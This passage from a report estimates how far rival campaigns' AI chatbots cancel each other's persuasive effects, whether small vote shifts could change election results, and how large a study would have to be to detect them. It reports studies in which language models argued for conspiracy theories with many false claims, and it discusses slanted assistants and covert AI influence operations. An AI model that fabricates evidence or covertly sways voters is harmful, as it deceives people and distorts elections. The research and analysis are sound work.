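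### Subtracting one side from the other

With two campaigns, A and B, the calculation becomes:

net votes moved for A = voters × (A's reach × A's effect − B's reach × B's effect)

Each effect here is what remains on election day, after adjusting for retention and any field discount. In the earlier formula, the share cancelled is B's product divided by A's. If A's chatbot moves 1,000 votes and B's moves 400 the other way, B cancels 40 per cent of A's gain.

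The table gives three cases for the invented state, with one third of each effect remaining on election day and no field discount.

| Case | Votes A moves at first | Votes B moves at first | Net votes for A at first | Net votes for A on election day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal sides: 50,000 conversations each, 2.1 points each | 1,050 | 1,050 | 0 | 0 |
| Unequal effects: 50,000 conversations each, 2.1 and 1.4 points | 1,050 | 700 | 350 | 117 |
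| Unequal reach: 50,000 and 10,000 conversations, 2.1 points each | 1,050 | 210 | 840 | 280 |

The unequal effects come from Lin and colleagues' measurements of the pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots. Futurism's *Based Voters* gives higher figures, one participant in 21 for Harris and one in 35 for Trump, but the ratio is similar. A gap of 0.7 points could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that either side has a lasting advantage.

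A stable margin is poor evidence that nobody was persuaded. When the sides are equal, the margin does not move, but 2,100 people have changed their vote if all the gains come from voters switching sides. If each campaign talked to 20 per cent of voters instead of one per cent, about 42,000 people would change their vote and the margin would still not move.

Two sides with equal access to chatbots may still use them unequally. If a new model doubles the effect of every conversation for both sides, the 840 net votes in the last row become 1,680. In the county comparisons of television advertising, a party's lead likewise grew with its advertising advantage over the other party.

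Identical chatbots can also fail to cancel out if one candidate is well ahead. Suppose A has 60 per cent support, and each candidate's chatbot talks to a random 50,000 voters and converts 4 per cent of the opposing supporters it reaches. A's chatbot reaches 20,000 opponents and converts 800, while B's reaches 30,000 and converts 1,200. B gains a net 400 votes because its chatbot reaches more opposing supporters.

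### Voters who hear both sides

Most of this cancellation doesn't require any voter to talk to both chatbots. If each campaign independently reaches one per cent of voters, only about 500 people in the invented state talk to both. At 20 per cent reach, 200,000 do, which is a fifth of each side's audience. The real overlap would probably be larger because, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, rival campaigns often compete for the same people. For voters who talk to both, subtracting one effect from the other is correct only if each chatbot has the same effect as it would alone.

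Political scientists have tested whether opposing messages cancel out by using competing frames, which emphasize different considerations on the same issue. For example, a hate group's planned rally can be framed as a matter of free speech or of public safety. Druckman describes research from 2004 suggesting that two clashing frames could cancel out. Chong and Druckman disagreed in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), which tested how adults and students responded to frames about such a rally and about limits to urban growth. According to Adam Brown's notes on the paper, they used a strong and a weak frame for each side, whereas most earlier experiments had shown people one frame or none and so exaggerated the importance of framing in real politics.

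Research has found that competition between persuaders makes people think harder and choose the argument they consider stronger. When a public safety argument came from a credible source and a free speech argument did not, the public safety argument won. This finding is hard to use for forecasting because researchers identify strong arguments by asking people which ones seem strong. Druckman calls this close to a tautology and cites evidence that people guess what will persuade no better than chance. He also notes that studies of competitive persuasion are still rare.

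The order of messages matters when they arrive at different times. Chong and Druckman's 2010 experiments, described by The Journalist's Resource, varied this order. The first examined 1,302 people's views on the Patriot Act, an American anti-terrorism law. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) report that people tended to give more weight to the latest message because they could recall the earlier one less easily. The calculation for the invented state gives a similar result. If A holds its 50,000 conversations a month before the election and B holds the same number the day before, A has 350 votes left and B has up to 1,050, a net gain of up to 700 votes for B.

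Waiting is not always the better strategy, however. In the experiment by Druckman, Fein and Leeper, people who first heard that universal health care would reduce inequality then chose articles that made the same case. When they later heard about its economic costs, they rejected the argument. According to Druckman, recent messages have the advantage mainly among people who dislike thinking an issue through. A campaign could therefore do better by talking early to voters who follow politics and later to undecided voters who do not.

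### Two chatbots and one listener

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, put two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on opposite sides of a factual question, such as whether supersonic airliners ever had an established market. Each copy wrote three short arguments, and non-experts chose between the two answers before and after reading them. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single copy argued for one answer, sometimes the wrong one, accuracy did not improve.

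If equally able opponents cancelled out, accuracy should not have changed. The result suggests that the side with the better facts keeps some advantage, but the evidence is modest. The percentages imply a group of about 92 people, whose initial accuracy was below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The questions also had correct answers, unlike a choice between two candidates. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) made a similar comparison using claims about COVID-19, and its judges also had to rely on the arguments alone.

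The only evidence on opinions is a small experiment, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), with 83 participants. Of those who talked to chatbots that always disagreed with them, 59 per cent changed their opinion, compared with 31 per cent in a balanced condition, which fits partial cancellation. But 33 per cent also changed their opinion after talking to chatbots that agreed with them, so some of the change probably had little to do with being contradicted.

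A second conversation can undo the persuasive effect of the first. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had a language model argue for or against it. The first of four experiments used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 0–100 scale. A second conversation, in which the model rebutted the false claims from the first, lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level.

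A rival campaign could not expect to do as well as the second chatbot, which knew exactly what the first had said and answered it immediately. Participants also learned that the first chatbot had misled them, and the second was usually arguing for the truth, because about nine in ten of the theories were false. The experiment shows that AI persuasion can be reversed under good conditions, but not that the last speaker always wins.

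In the same study, the same model argued one side to one group and the opposite side to a similar group. The table shows how far beliefs moved toward the model's assigned position.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 1.5 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | −1.0 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | −6.4 |
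| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | −9.2 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 2.4 |

For the two versions of GPT-4o that were free to lie, the two sides' effects nearly cancelled out. Telling the model to be accurate changed this by weakening the side with the worse facts, partly because the model sometimes refused to argue for the theory or ended up arguing against it. If suppliers imposed such a rule on campaign chatbots, giving candidates equal access to them would favour whichever one had the better evidence. The differences for the last three models are less certain because each was tested on fewer people.

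Opposing persuaders may cancel out less completely in what people pass on to others than in what they privately believe. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Arguing against a theory cut the share who would publicly post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points, while arguing for it had little effect on posting. Costello and colleagues suggest that debunking could therefore have an advantage where opposing chatbots compete, even if both change private beliefs equally. Elections rarely offer such a clear contrast between true and false, so the advantage would probably be smaller there.

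### When one side keeps an advantage

A campaign that adopts chatbots first faces no equal opponent for a time. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) predicted that one political side would do most of the campaigning with AI in 2026. The prediction is hard to check because the companies' clients prefer secrecy and several of the campaigns in press reports were Democratic. The other side can also respond by conventional means. Going by the British experiments, an equal number of conversations with professional canvassers would cancel about half of the AI's effect, though holding that many conversations would be the harder part.

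A campaign without AI could make up some of the difference with adverts, which had at least roughly half of a chatbot's effect per person in experiments by Chen and colleagues. A funding advantage lasts longer than a head start with AI, because a rival can copy a chatbot within weeks but may never match a larger budget. But the richer campaign gains only from the conversations its opponent cannot match, and each additional conversation costs more as willing voters run out.

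A rival can also weaken A's chatbot without running its own. If everyone who talked to A's chatbot first saw the message about party bias from *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, the same 28 per cent reduction would cut 1,050 votes to 756. A neutral warning would affect both sides. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning, shown to randomly chosen people before a model tried to change their minds. A warning that halved both sides' effects would also halve the net votes moved.

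One side's model may also refuse to argue for that side. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, when told to promote a conspiracy theory, tried to do so in only 21 per cent of conversations. More often it argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. A campaign could lose votes to its opponent if its model argued against its message in this way. But it could switch to one of the other three models, which followed the same instruction in 88 to 97 per cent of conversations. Refusals are also less likely for ordinary campaign arguments, since the models in the Nature experiment argued for both Harris and Trump.

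Switching suppliers would not help a campaign if all the leading ones refused to argue for the same positions. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access. A widely used assistant that leaned the same way with all its users would have a similar effect without any campaign being involved.

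In a local race or referendum, a persuader may have no opponent to cancel its effect. In the Massachusetts experiment on psychedelic drugs, one chatbot alone might have moved people without extreme views by about 11 scale points, half the gap between the two sides. An organized "no" campaign with the same reach could cancel most of that. Druckman notes that views of policies are easier to change than views of people, which makes an unopposed campaign on a ballot measure more worrying than one for a candidate. Even without an opposing campaign, newspapers, official voter guides and neighbours also supply arguments, though they rarely reach the same people at the same moment. A funder who saw a large, one-sided effort could also organize a response, if there was still time.

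A message sent just before the vote leaves the least time for a reply, and its effect has little time to fade. But the field experiments found that late persuasion is harder in general elections, and both sides can save their conversations for the last day. Rebuttals can also be quick. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested conversations in the days after the 2024 assassination attempt on Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk, and found that they reduced conspiracy beliefs more than a fact sheet or an unrelated chat did. However, the researchers recruited people who already held those beliefs, whereas a campaign would have to find the voters who had heard a claim the evening before. A rebuttal that takes a few days would also come too late to answer a message sent on election morning.

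Covert persuasion is even harder to counter, because an opponent may not know the conversations are taking place. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. If such an operation held 50,000 conversations that were as persuasive as the pro-Harris chatbot's, it would move 1,050 votes at first, and the other campaign would have no reason to increase its own efforts. But that campaign's ordinary messages still reach some of the same voters, and they can win votes back without mentioning the covert claims. A foreign government also has to get people to reply without openly saying who it is. The danger is greatest when a covert operation finds a large audience in a small contest where nobody else is campaigning.

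### What equal campaigns still cost

Two equal campaigns cost money even if they move no net votes. At the Meta advert price of $3.68 per conversation, 50,000 conversations cost each side $184,000, or $368,000 in total. Neither side can safely stop, because it would then fall behind by 350 votes on election day. Both would be better off if they agreed not to start, but each would then have a reason to break the agreement.

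Competition could also change what a campaign wants people to believe. *Polarization by Design* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which two rival elites use cheap persuasion technology to shape public opinion. When opinion is close to an even split, whoever holds power can tip it cheaply, but so can a rival who may replace them. Each therefore has a reason to push opinion to where it would be expensive to reverse, which can make society less polarized. The model is not based on data, but it shows that two evenly matched persuaders can still change public opinion.

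When opposing campaigns cancel out each other's effect on the vote, voters still hear the false claims from both. Suppose each of the two campaigns' 100,000 conversations contains 12 checkable claims, as in the British experiment with slowed-down models, and 5 per cent are false, which is close to the rate Costello and colleagues found when they told GPT-4o to be accurate. Voters would then receive 60,000 false claims. Models allowed to invent evidence were far less accurate. When they argued for conspiracy theories, 41 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's claims were false, as were 82 per cent of Grok 4's and 89 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's.

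Rand told Scientific American that a chatbot starts making things up once it runs out of accurate evidence, so a contest to supply more claims could produce more false ones. The two sides also may not mislead people equally. PsyPost reports that chatbots for right-wing candidates made more false statements than those for left-wing candidates, even with identical instructions to stick to the facts. Voters are unlikely to punish the less accurate side. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

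## Whether a net shift changes a result, and whether it could be detected

A net shift changes who wins only if it is larger than the margin. In Florida in 2000, almost any shift would have been large enough. The US Federal Election Commission's official record, *Federal Elections 2000*, gives George W. Bush 2,912,790 votes and Al Gore 2,912,253. Bush's lead of 537 votes, or 0.009 percentage points, made him president.

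The last three presidential elections each depended on a combination of three states. A candidate needs a majority of the 538 electoral votes, and almost every state gives all of its votes to whoever wins there. In 2016, Hillary Clinton could most easily have won by also carrying Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and she needed all three. Joe Biden won the national vote by more than seven million in 2020, but he won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by less than one percentage point each, according to Electoral Vote Map's *2020 Election Results*. Without them, he and Donald Trump would have tied at 269 electoral votes, and the House of Representatives would have chosen the president. In 2024 Trump won by 312 to 226, according to the National Archives' *2024 Electoral College Results*. Kamala Harris would have reached exactly 270 with Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania. Wisconsin was the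 closest of these, with 1,697,626 votes for Trump and 1,668,229 for Harris in the returns that Akashic tabulates.

Some elections have a different kind of threshold. A German party normally needs 5 per cent of the vote to enter parliament in proportion to its support, and in February 2025 the BSW fell 9,529 votes short out of nearly 50 million. If it had got in, the two parties that formed the government would not have had a majority. Gemini hardly ever recommended the BSW in Atkinson and Saproza's test, but the model they used came out after the election and cannot have affected it.

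In November 2026, several US House seats were decided by a few hundred votes. Jake Johnson won Minnesota's 1st district by 163,154 votes to 162,837 after a hand recount, according to the Rio Times' *Minnesota Recount Flips a US House Seat* (2026). The margin was 330 votes out of 287,000 in North Carolina's 5th district (Associated Press, *Chuck Hubbard defeats Rep. Virginia Foxx after a recount*, 2026) and fewer than 400 out of about 196,000 in Tennessee's 4th (Associated Press, *Democrat Victoria Broderick wins Tennessee House seat, ousting Rep. Scott DesJarlais*, 2026). The closest Senate race was in Mississippi, where Scott Colom led by 5,611 votes in the 12 November count cited in Higham's *Closest Senate races in history as Scott Colom clinches victory* (2026).

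| Contest | Margin in votes | Margin in percentage points | Fewest switched votes that would have changed the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Florida, 2000 | 537 | 0.009 | 269 |
| Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, 2016 | 10,704; 22,748; 44,292 | 0.22; 0.76; 0.72 | 38,875 |
| Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin, 2020 | 10,457; 11,779; 20,682 | 0.31; 0.24; 0.63 | 21,461 |
| Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania, 2024 | 29,397; 80,103; 120,266 | 0.86; 1.41; 1.71 | 114,885 |
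| BSW and the 5 per cent threshold, Germany, 2025 | 9,529 | 0.02 | 9,529 |
| Mississippi, US Senate, 2026 | 5,611 | 0.58 | 2,806 |
| Minnesota 1st, US House, 2026 | 317 | 0.10 | 159 |
| North Carolina 5th, US House, 2026 | 330 | 0.11 | 166 |
| Tennessee 4th, US House, 2026 | Fewer than 400 | 0.18 | At most 200 |

The figures for 2000 to 2025 are official results. Those for 2026 come from recounts or late counts and may differ slightly from the certified totals. The German figure does not follow the two-for-one rule, because a party trying to reach a fixed share gains only one vote from each switcher.

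The last column makes presidential elections look easier to change than they are. The 38,875 voters in 2016 would have had to switch in exactly the right numbers in each of three states. A chatbot that worked equally well everywhere would have needed to change the margin by 0.76 points to flip Wisconsin, which was more than the other two states required. It would have needed 0.63 points in 2020 and 1.71 in 2024.

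### Close races are known only afterwards

A campaign that wants to work where a few hundred votes will matter has to identify the race in advance. Few people expected a close race in Mississippi, which Trump had won by 23 points in 2024. The Cook Political Report still rated the Senate race "Likely Republican" on election night, according to NPR's *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi Senate race* (2026), and national Democrats had spent little there until the closing days. In Tennessee, WPLN News' *DesJarlais concedes, Tennessee District 4 officially flips blue* (2026) reports that Victoria Broderick won after raising less than $100,000. She had lost to the same opponent two years earlier, when he took 70 per cent of the vote.

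Even two elections with much the same voters can have very different results. Higham describes the closest Senate race in American history, in New Hampshire in 1974. The first count put Louis Wyman ahead by 355 votes, a recount put John Durkin ahead by 10, and a second recount put Wyman ahead by two. After a long dispute, the state held the election again, and Durkin won by 27,000 votes.

Modern vote counts are much more precise than forecasts. A Minnesota television station that checked recounts in US House races back to 1986 found that the largest change was 121 votes, according to The Rio Times. Forecasts routinely miss by several percentage points, which in a state with 5 million voters means 100,000 votes or more. A small effect would have changed the result in Florida in 2000, but that example is not very informative because it was chosen after the margin was known. A campaign or regulator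 deciding what to do before an election needs to know the chance that a shift of a given size will change the winner.

### The chance that a shift changes the winner

Suppose a forecaster expects a tie, and past errors suggest a standard deviation of three points. This means that the final margin will be within three points of a tie about two times in three. A chatbot then adds a small amount to candidate A's margin. It changes the winner only if A would otherwise have lost by less than that amount. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the chance of this is:

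chance of changing the winner ≈ change in margin ÷ (2.5 × standard deviation)

The 2.5 is the square root of 2π and comes from the height of the bell curve at its centre. A 0.1-point change in the margin has a 1.3 per cent chance of changing the winner, and a 0.5-point change has a 6.6 per cent chance. In the invented state with 5 million voters, 2,500 people would have to switch their votes to produce the smaller change and 12,500 to produce the larger. Each switched vote adds about one chance in 190,000 of changing the winner.

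The chance that the 0.5-point change makes A the winner falls quickly if the race isn't expected to be close. It is 4.4 per cent if A is expected to lose by three points, and about 1 per cent if A is expected to lose by six. The chance is also lower in a race that looks tied if the forecast is less accurate. With a standard deviation of five points, it falls from 6.6 to 4.0 per cent, because very close results are less likely.

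A 1.3 per cent chance of changing the winner means that the shift would change the result in about one of every 75 elections that looked tied beforehand. That is not the power to decide elections at will, but when the presidency is at stake, it is worth a great deal of money to a campaign, and it is a serious matter if the shift comes from a hidden instruction.

### One shift across many seats

In an election for a parliament or congress, a small shift could change the result in any of many seats. Suppose 40 seats look tied, each with the same three-point uncertainty, and a chatbot changes the margin by 0.5 points in all of them. Each seat then has a 6.6 per cent chance of a different winner, so on average the shift changes the winner in between two and three seats. A 0.1-point shift would change about half a seat on average. If the forecasting errors in different seats are unrelated, the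 chance that at least one seat has a different winner is 94 per cent for the larger shift and 41 per cent for the smaller.

In practice the errors are related, because a good year for a party helps it almost everywhere. The average number of changed seats stays the same, but many years have none and a few have several.

A small shift in votes is much less likely to change which party controls the chamber than to change the winner of at least one seat. Suppose the two parties are expected to win equal numbers of seats, and the forecast of one party's total has a standard deviation of 15 seats. A shift that gains one party two or three seats then has about a 7 per cent chance of changing the majority, roughly the same as the chance of changing a single tied race. Having many seats makes it likely that a small shift changes at least one of them, but doesn't make it more likely to change control.

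In the 2026 midterms, a small shift in votes could have changed individual House races, but changing control of the House would have taken a much larger one. At most 525 voters switching in the right places would have reversed the results in Minnesota's 1st, North Carolina's 5th and Tennessee's 4th districts. Democrats won the national House vote by 14 points, according to NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026). They had 260 seats by early December and needed 218 for a majority, so Republicans would have had to win another 43 to take it from them.

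A small shift could, however, have changed control of the North Carolina state senate. Wooten (2026), in *Election 2026*, reports that Republicans kept a 26–24 majority and won the last seat to be settled by 227 votes. If 114 people had switched their votes in that district, the chamber would have been tied, and the lieutenant governor, currently a Democrat, breaks ties. A campaign would have needed to know in advance which of the 50 districts would decide the majority.

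Smaller electorates produce smaller winning margins, counted in votes. Four candidates for the New Hampshire House of Representatives won by one vote in 2026, according to Political Wire's *Recounts Find Four Who Won by a Single Vote* (2026). But a chatbot also has fewer people to talk to in a small district. If it reached 1 per cent of a district with 2,500 voters, it would have 25 conversations, and at the 2.1 points measured for Harris, those would gain about half a vote before any of the effect faded. The result depends on the shift in percentage points, which is the same in a small race as in a large one if reach and effect are the same. Local races are easier to change mainly because voters know less about the candidates.

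### Low, middle and high estimates

The table below shows the whole calculation for the invented state. The campaign texts voters a month before a contest between two well-known candidates. The assistant is a general-purpose one with an unintended political lean.

| Quantity | Campaign, low | Campaign, middle | Campaign, high | Assistant, low | Assistant, middle | Assistant, high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
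| Reach | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 13% | 13% | 20% |
| Immediate effect on votes, in points | 1.3 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Retention | 25% | 33% | 50% | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| Field discount | 17.5% | 50% | 100% | 17.5% | 50% | 100% |
| Share cancelled | 67% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Net votes moved | 5 | 88 | 2,500 | 0 | 542 | 7,500 |
| Change in margin if all are switches, in points | 0.0002 | 0.0035 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
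| Chance of changing the winner of a tied race | 0.003% | 0.05% | 1.3% | 0% | 0.3% | 4.0% |

Most of these values come from measurements, but some are judgements. The campaign's low effect assumes an audience of mostly supporters. Its high effect of 5.0 points comes from Canada, so it is generous for a presidential race. The middle value for the field discount, 50 per cent, is a guess, because nobody has measured this discount for chatbots. The assistant's effects range from zero to the largest effect that the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues could not rule out.

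With the middle values, a campaign would change the winner of a tied race about once in 2,000 elections. Even with the most favourable values, a campaign would have changed only three of the results in the table of margins: Florida in 2000, the BSW's failure to reach 5 per cent in 2025 and Minnesota's 1st district in 2026. The middle estimate for the assistant is about six times the campaign's, but it depends on an effect that no experiment has detected. If the supplier told the assistant to argue for one candidate, the earlier figure of 4,700 votes would give a 2.5 per cent chance of changing the winner, or about 1.2 per cent after a 50 per cent field discount.

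These figures are for one chatbot in one race. A ballot measure could easily produce a larger shift. If the effect were 7.2 points, as it was for Pierre Poilievre in Canada, and there were no organized opposition, the campaign's middle estimate would rise from 88 votes to 600.

### How the errors multiply

The campaign's high estimate is more than 500 times its low one, although no single factor varies more than about sixfold. This range overstates the uncertainty because the factors are unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest together. A better range allows errors in different factors to offset each other.

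Suppose each of the five factors might be three times too high or three times too low. If all five were wrong in the same direction, the answer would be wrong by 3⁵, or 243 times. But if the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low. On a logarithmic scale, independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

uncertainty of the product = exp(√5 × ln 3) ≈ 12

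The middle estimate of 88 votes is therefore uncertain by a factor of about twelve in either direction, which gives a range from about 7 to about 1,000 votes.

This is still an approximation, because some factors have a ceiling. A field discount of 50 per cent leaves half the effect, and half of that survives the opponent's reply. Each of these shares can at most double, so the true effect is more likely to be far below the estimate than far above it. The opponent may also win more votes than the campaign does, which would make the true effect negative, and a range built by multiplying these factors cannot include negative values. However, the errors may not be independent. Voters who know little about the candidates are probably easier to persuade and also hear less from the other side, so an underestimate of one factor may come with an underestimate of another.

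Knowing one of the five factors exactly would reduce the total uncertainty only from twelvefold to ninefold. The reduction would be larger if that factor were the most uncertain one. If the field discount were uncertain tenfold and the other four factors threefold, the total would be uncertain about 24-fold, and measuring the discount would reduce that to ninefold. This is a reason for researchers to run the next experiment inside a real campaign instead of adding another survey.

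### How many people it takes to detect a small effect

Suppose researchers randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot or not, and later find out how everybody voted. If votes split evenly, chance alone makes the two groups differ a little. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual standard of statistical significance, they need:

people in each group ≈ 3.92 ÷ effect²

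Detecting an effect of 0.5 percentage points requires about 160,000 people in each group. Detecting an effect of 0.1 points requires about 4 million, because an effect one fifth as large needs 25 times as many people.

With the middle values above, each conversation still has an effect of 0.35 points on election day, before counting the opponent's conversations. Detecting an effect that small takes about 320,000 people in each group, far more than Prolific's active users in the United States. If the comparison includes everyone the campaign texted, only one in a hundred has a conversation, so the average effect is a hundred times smaller and the required sample is 10,000 times larger, or about 3 billion people in each group. Randomizing only among people who have already replied avoids this dilution, much as the doorstep experiments compared only people who had answered the door.

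Earlier information about the same people also reduces the sample needed, because most votes are predictable. If party and previous preference account for a share *R*² of the variation in votes, the sample needed falls to (1 − *R*²) times its original size. With an *R*² of 75 per cent, the samples of 160,000 and 4 million fall to 40,000 and 1 million. With 90 per cent, they fall to 16,000 and 400,000.

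Researchers can measure turnout from public records, as they did in the Facebook experiments. To measure vote choice, they have to survey people beforehand and again afterwards, and some people don't answer the second survey. This is a serious problem when the effect is so small. If the chatbot annoys a few of the opponent's supporters, and they skip the second survey slightly more often than people in the control group, the candidate's share among the remaining respondents can easily rise by 0.1 points without anyone having changed their vote. A larger sample does not remove this error.

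The suppliers of general-purpose assistants have enough users for such an experiment. Two groups of 4 million would together be little more than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users in 2025, although they are spread around the world. But a supplier does not know how its users vote either, and deliberately giving millions of them a slanted assistant to measure the effect would be hard to defend. A less objectionable test would compare the existing assistant with a more balanced version.

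Election returns alone cannot show whether a chatbot shifted the vote, because each election happens once and has no control group. If results typically differ from forecasts by three percentage points, a 0.1-point shift is too small to distinguish from ordinary forecast error. Detecting it would take about 14,000 elections with the chatbot and 14,000 without, assigned at random. Detecting a 0.5-point shift would take about 570 of each. A campaign could run the same test on precincts instead of elections by randomly choosing which ones to contact. It would need similar numbers of precincts if their results still varied by three points after adjusting for how each had voted before.

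Mississippi's Senate race shows how little a single result reveals about its causes. NPR attributes the shift there partly to a surge in Black turnout. CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset* (2026) mentions an unpopular war in Iran, high prices and late spending by national Democrats. Any of these that gained Colom more than 5,611 net votes changed the outcome, and several may have done so. The returns could neither confirm nor refute a vendor's claim that its chatbot also decided the race, or someone else's claim that AI had no influence on the midterms.

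### Outcomes where every change counts

Many of the things a chatbot might influence have no threshold. If 10 million people ask an assistant about a health screening and its answers lead one in a thousand more to attend, 10,000 more people are screened, however many others attend. An election has a threshold, so a 0.1-point change in the margin leaves the winner the same about 99 times in 100, even in a race that looks tied.

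Some outcomes also need no retention term, because the action is complete once someone takes it. Hackenburg and colleagues measured 21 pence in charity donations per conversation with an AI model. At that rate, a million conversations would raise £210,000. The charity would keep this money even if the effect later faded, though it could not count on more. The field discount still applies, since the participants were giving away a bonus they had just received.

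Opinions are harder to add up. An average shift of one scale point among a million people is likely to have more consequences if 20,000 of them moved 50 points than if everyone moved one. Similarly, a million people who each exercise one minute less a week probably suffer no measurable harm, while 10,000 who each exercise 100 minutes less may well be harmed. Adding up small changes is safest when each one is a whole action by one person, such as a vaccination or a donation.

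Population-level effects can also have thresholds. Measles stops spreading easily only when around 95 per cent of people are immune, so a small fall in vaccination matters more in a town near that level than in one far above it. In either town, each unvaccinated person still risks catching measles, whereas someone who doesn't vote or switches their vote in a safe seat runs no comparable risk.

### Do small effects add up? The dispute in psychology

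Psychologists have also debated how much small effects matter when multiplied over many cases. They often measure the size of an effect as a correlation, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. In *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (2019), David Funder and Daniel Ozer argued that researchers were too quick to dismiss small correlations. They described a correlation of 0.05 as very small for explaining a single event but potentially important over many events.

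One of their examples is a 1985 calculation by the psychologist Robert Abelson, who found that a baseball batter's skill has a correlation of only about 0.06 with the result of a single turn at bat, because luck dominates. But a regular player bats around 550 times in a season. If skill stays constant and luck varies independently each time, the correlation between skill and the season's average is about 0.8, because the luck averages out.

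Friedrich Götz, Samuel Gosling and Jason Rentfrow went further in *Small Effects* (2022), calling small effects the indispensable foundation of a cumulative psychology. They argued that most behaviour has many causes, so an honest study of any one cause will usually find a small effect, and that journals that demand large effects reward exaggeration. They also argued that a small effect can have large consequences when it acts repeatedly or on a whole population.

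In their reply, *Not All Effects Are Indispensable* (2023), Farid Anvari and colleagues agreed that dismissing every small effect was a mistake but worried that psychologists were beginning to treat every small effect as important. An effect found in one study may grow in a new setting, but it may also shrink, for example because people get used to a repeated message or compensate for what it changed. Anvari and colleagues wanted researchers who claim that an effect matters to set out the processes that could enlarge or shrink it, in a form that others can check.

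The baseball example is a poor model for repeated persuasion. A batter brings the same skill to every turn, whereas a second conversation with a chatbot may add less than the first, and part of the first one's effect has faded by then. Adding up effects across people does not depend on repetition, and here Funder and Ozer's point is arithmetic. An average gain of 0.1 percentage points among a million voters is 1,000 votes. But the average measured in a study may not hold for a million people who did not volunteer for it and who also hear from the other side. Anvari and colleagues are right that finding out requires evidence about each process, in this case retention, the field discount and cancellation.

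The effects in elections are also far smaller than those the psychologists had in mind. When votes split evenly and the two groups are the same size, a correlation of 0.05 means a difference of five percentage points in a candidate's share. No chatbot moved American presidential votes that far, and the 0.13-point average for campaign contact corresponds to a correlation of about 0.001. Detecting a correlation of 0.05 takes about 1,600 people in each group, few enough for researchers to follow the same people and test whether the effect lasts or builds up. For a correlation of 0.001 they would need about 4 million in each group, so an argument about accumulation has to rest mostly on assumptions.
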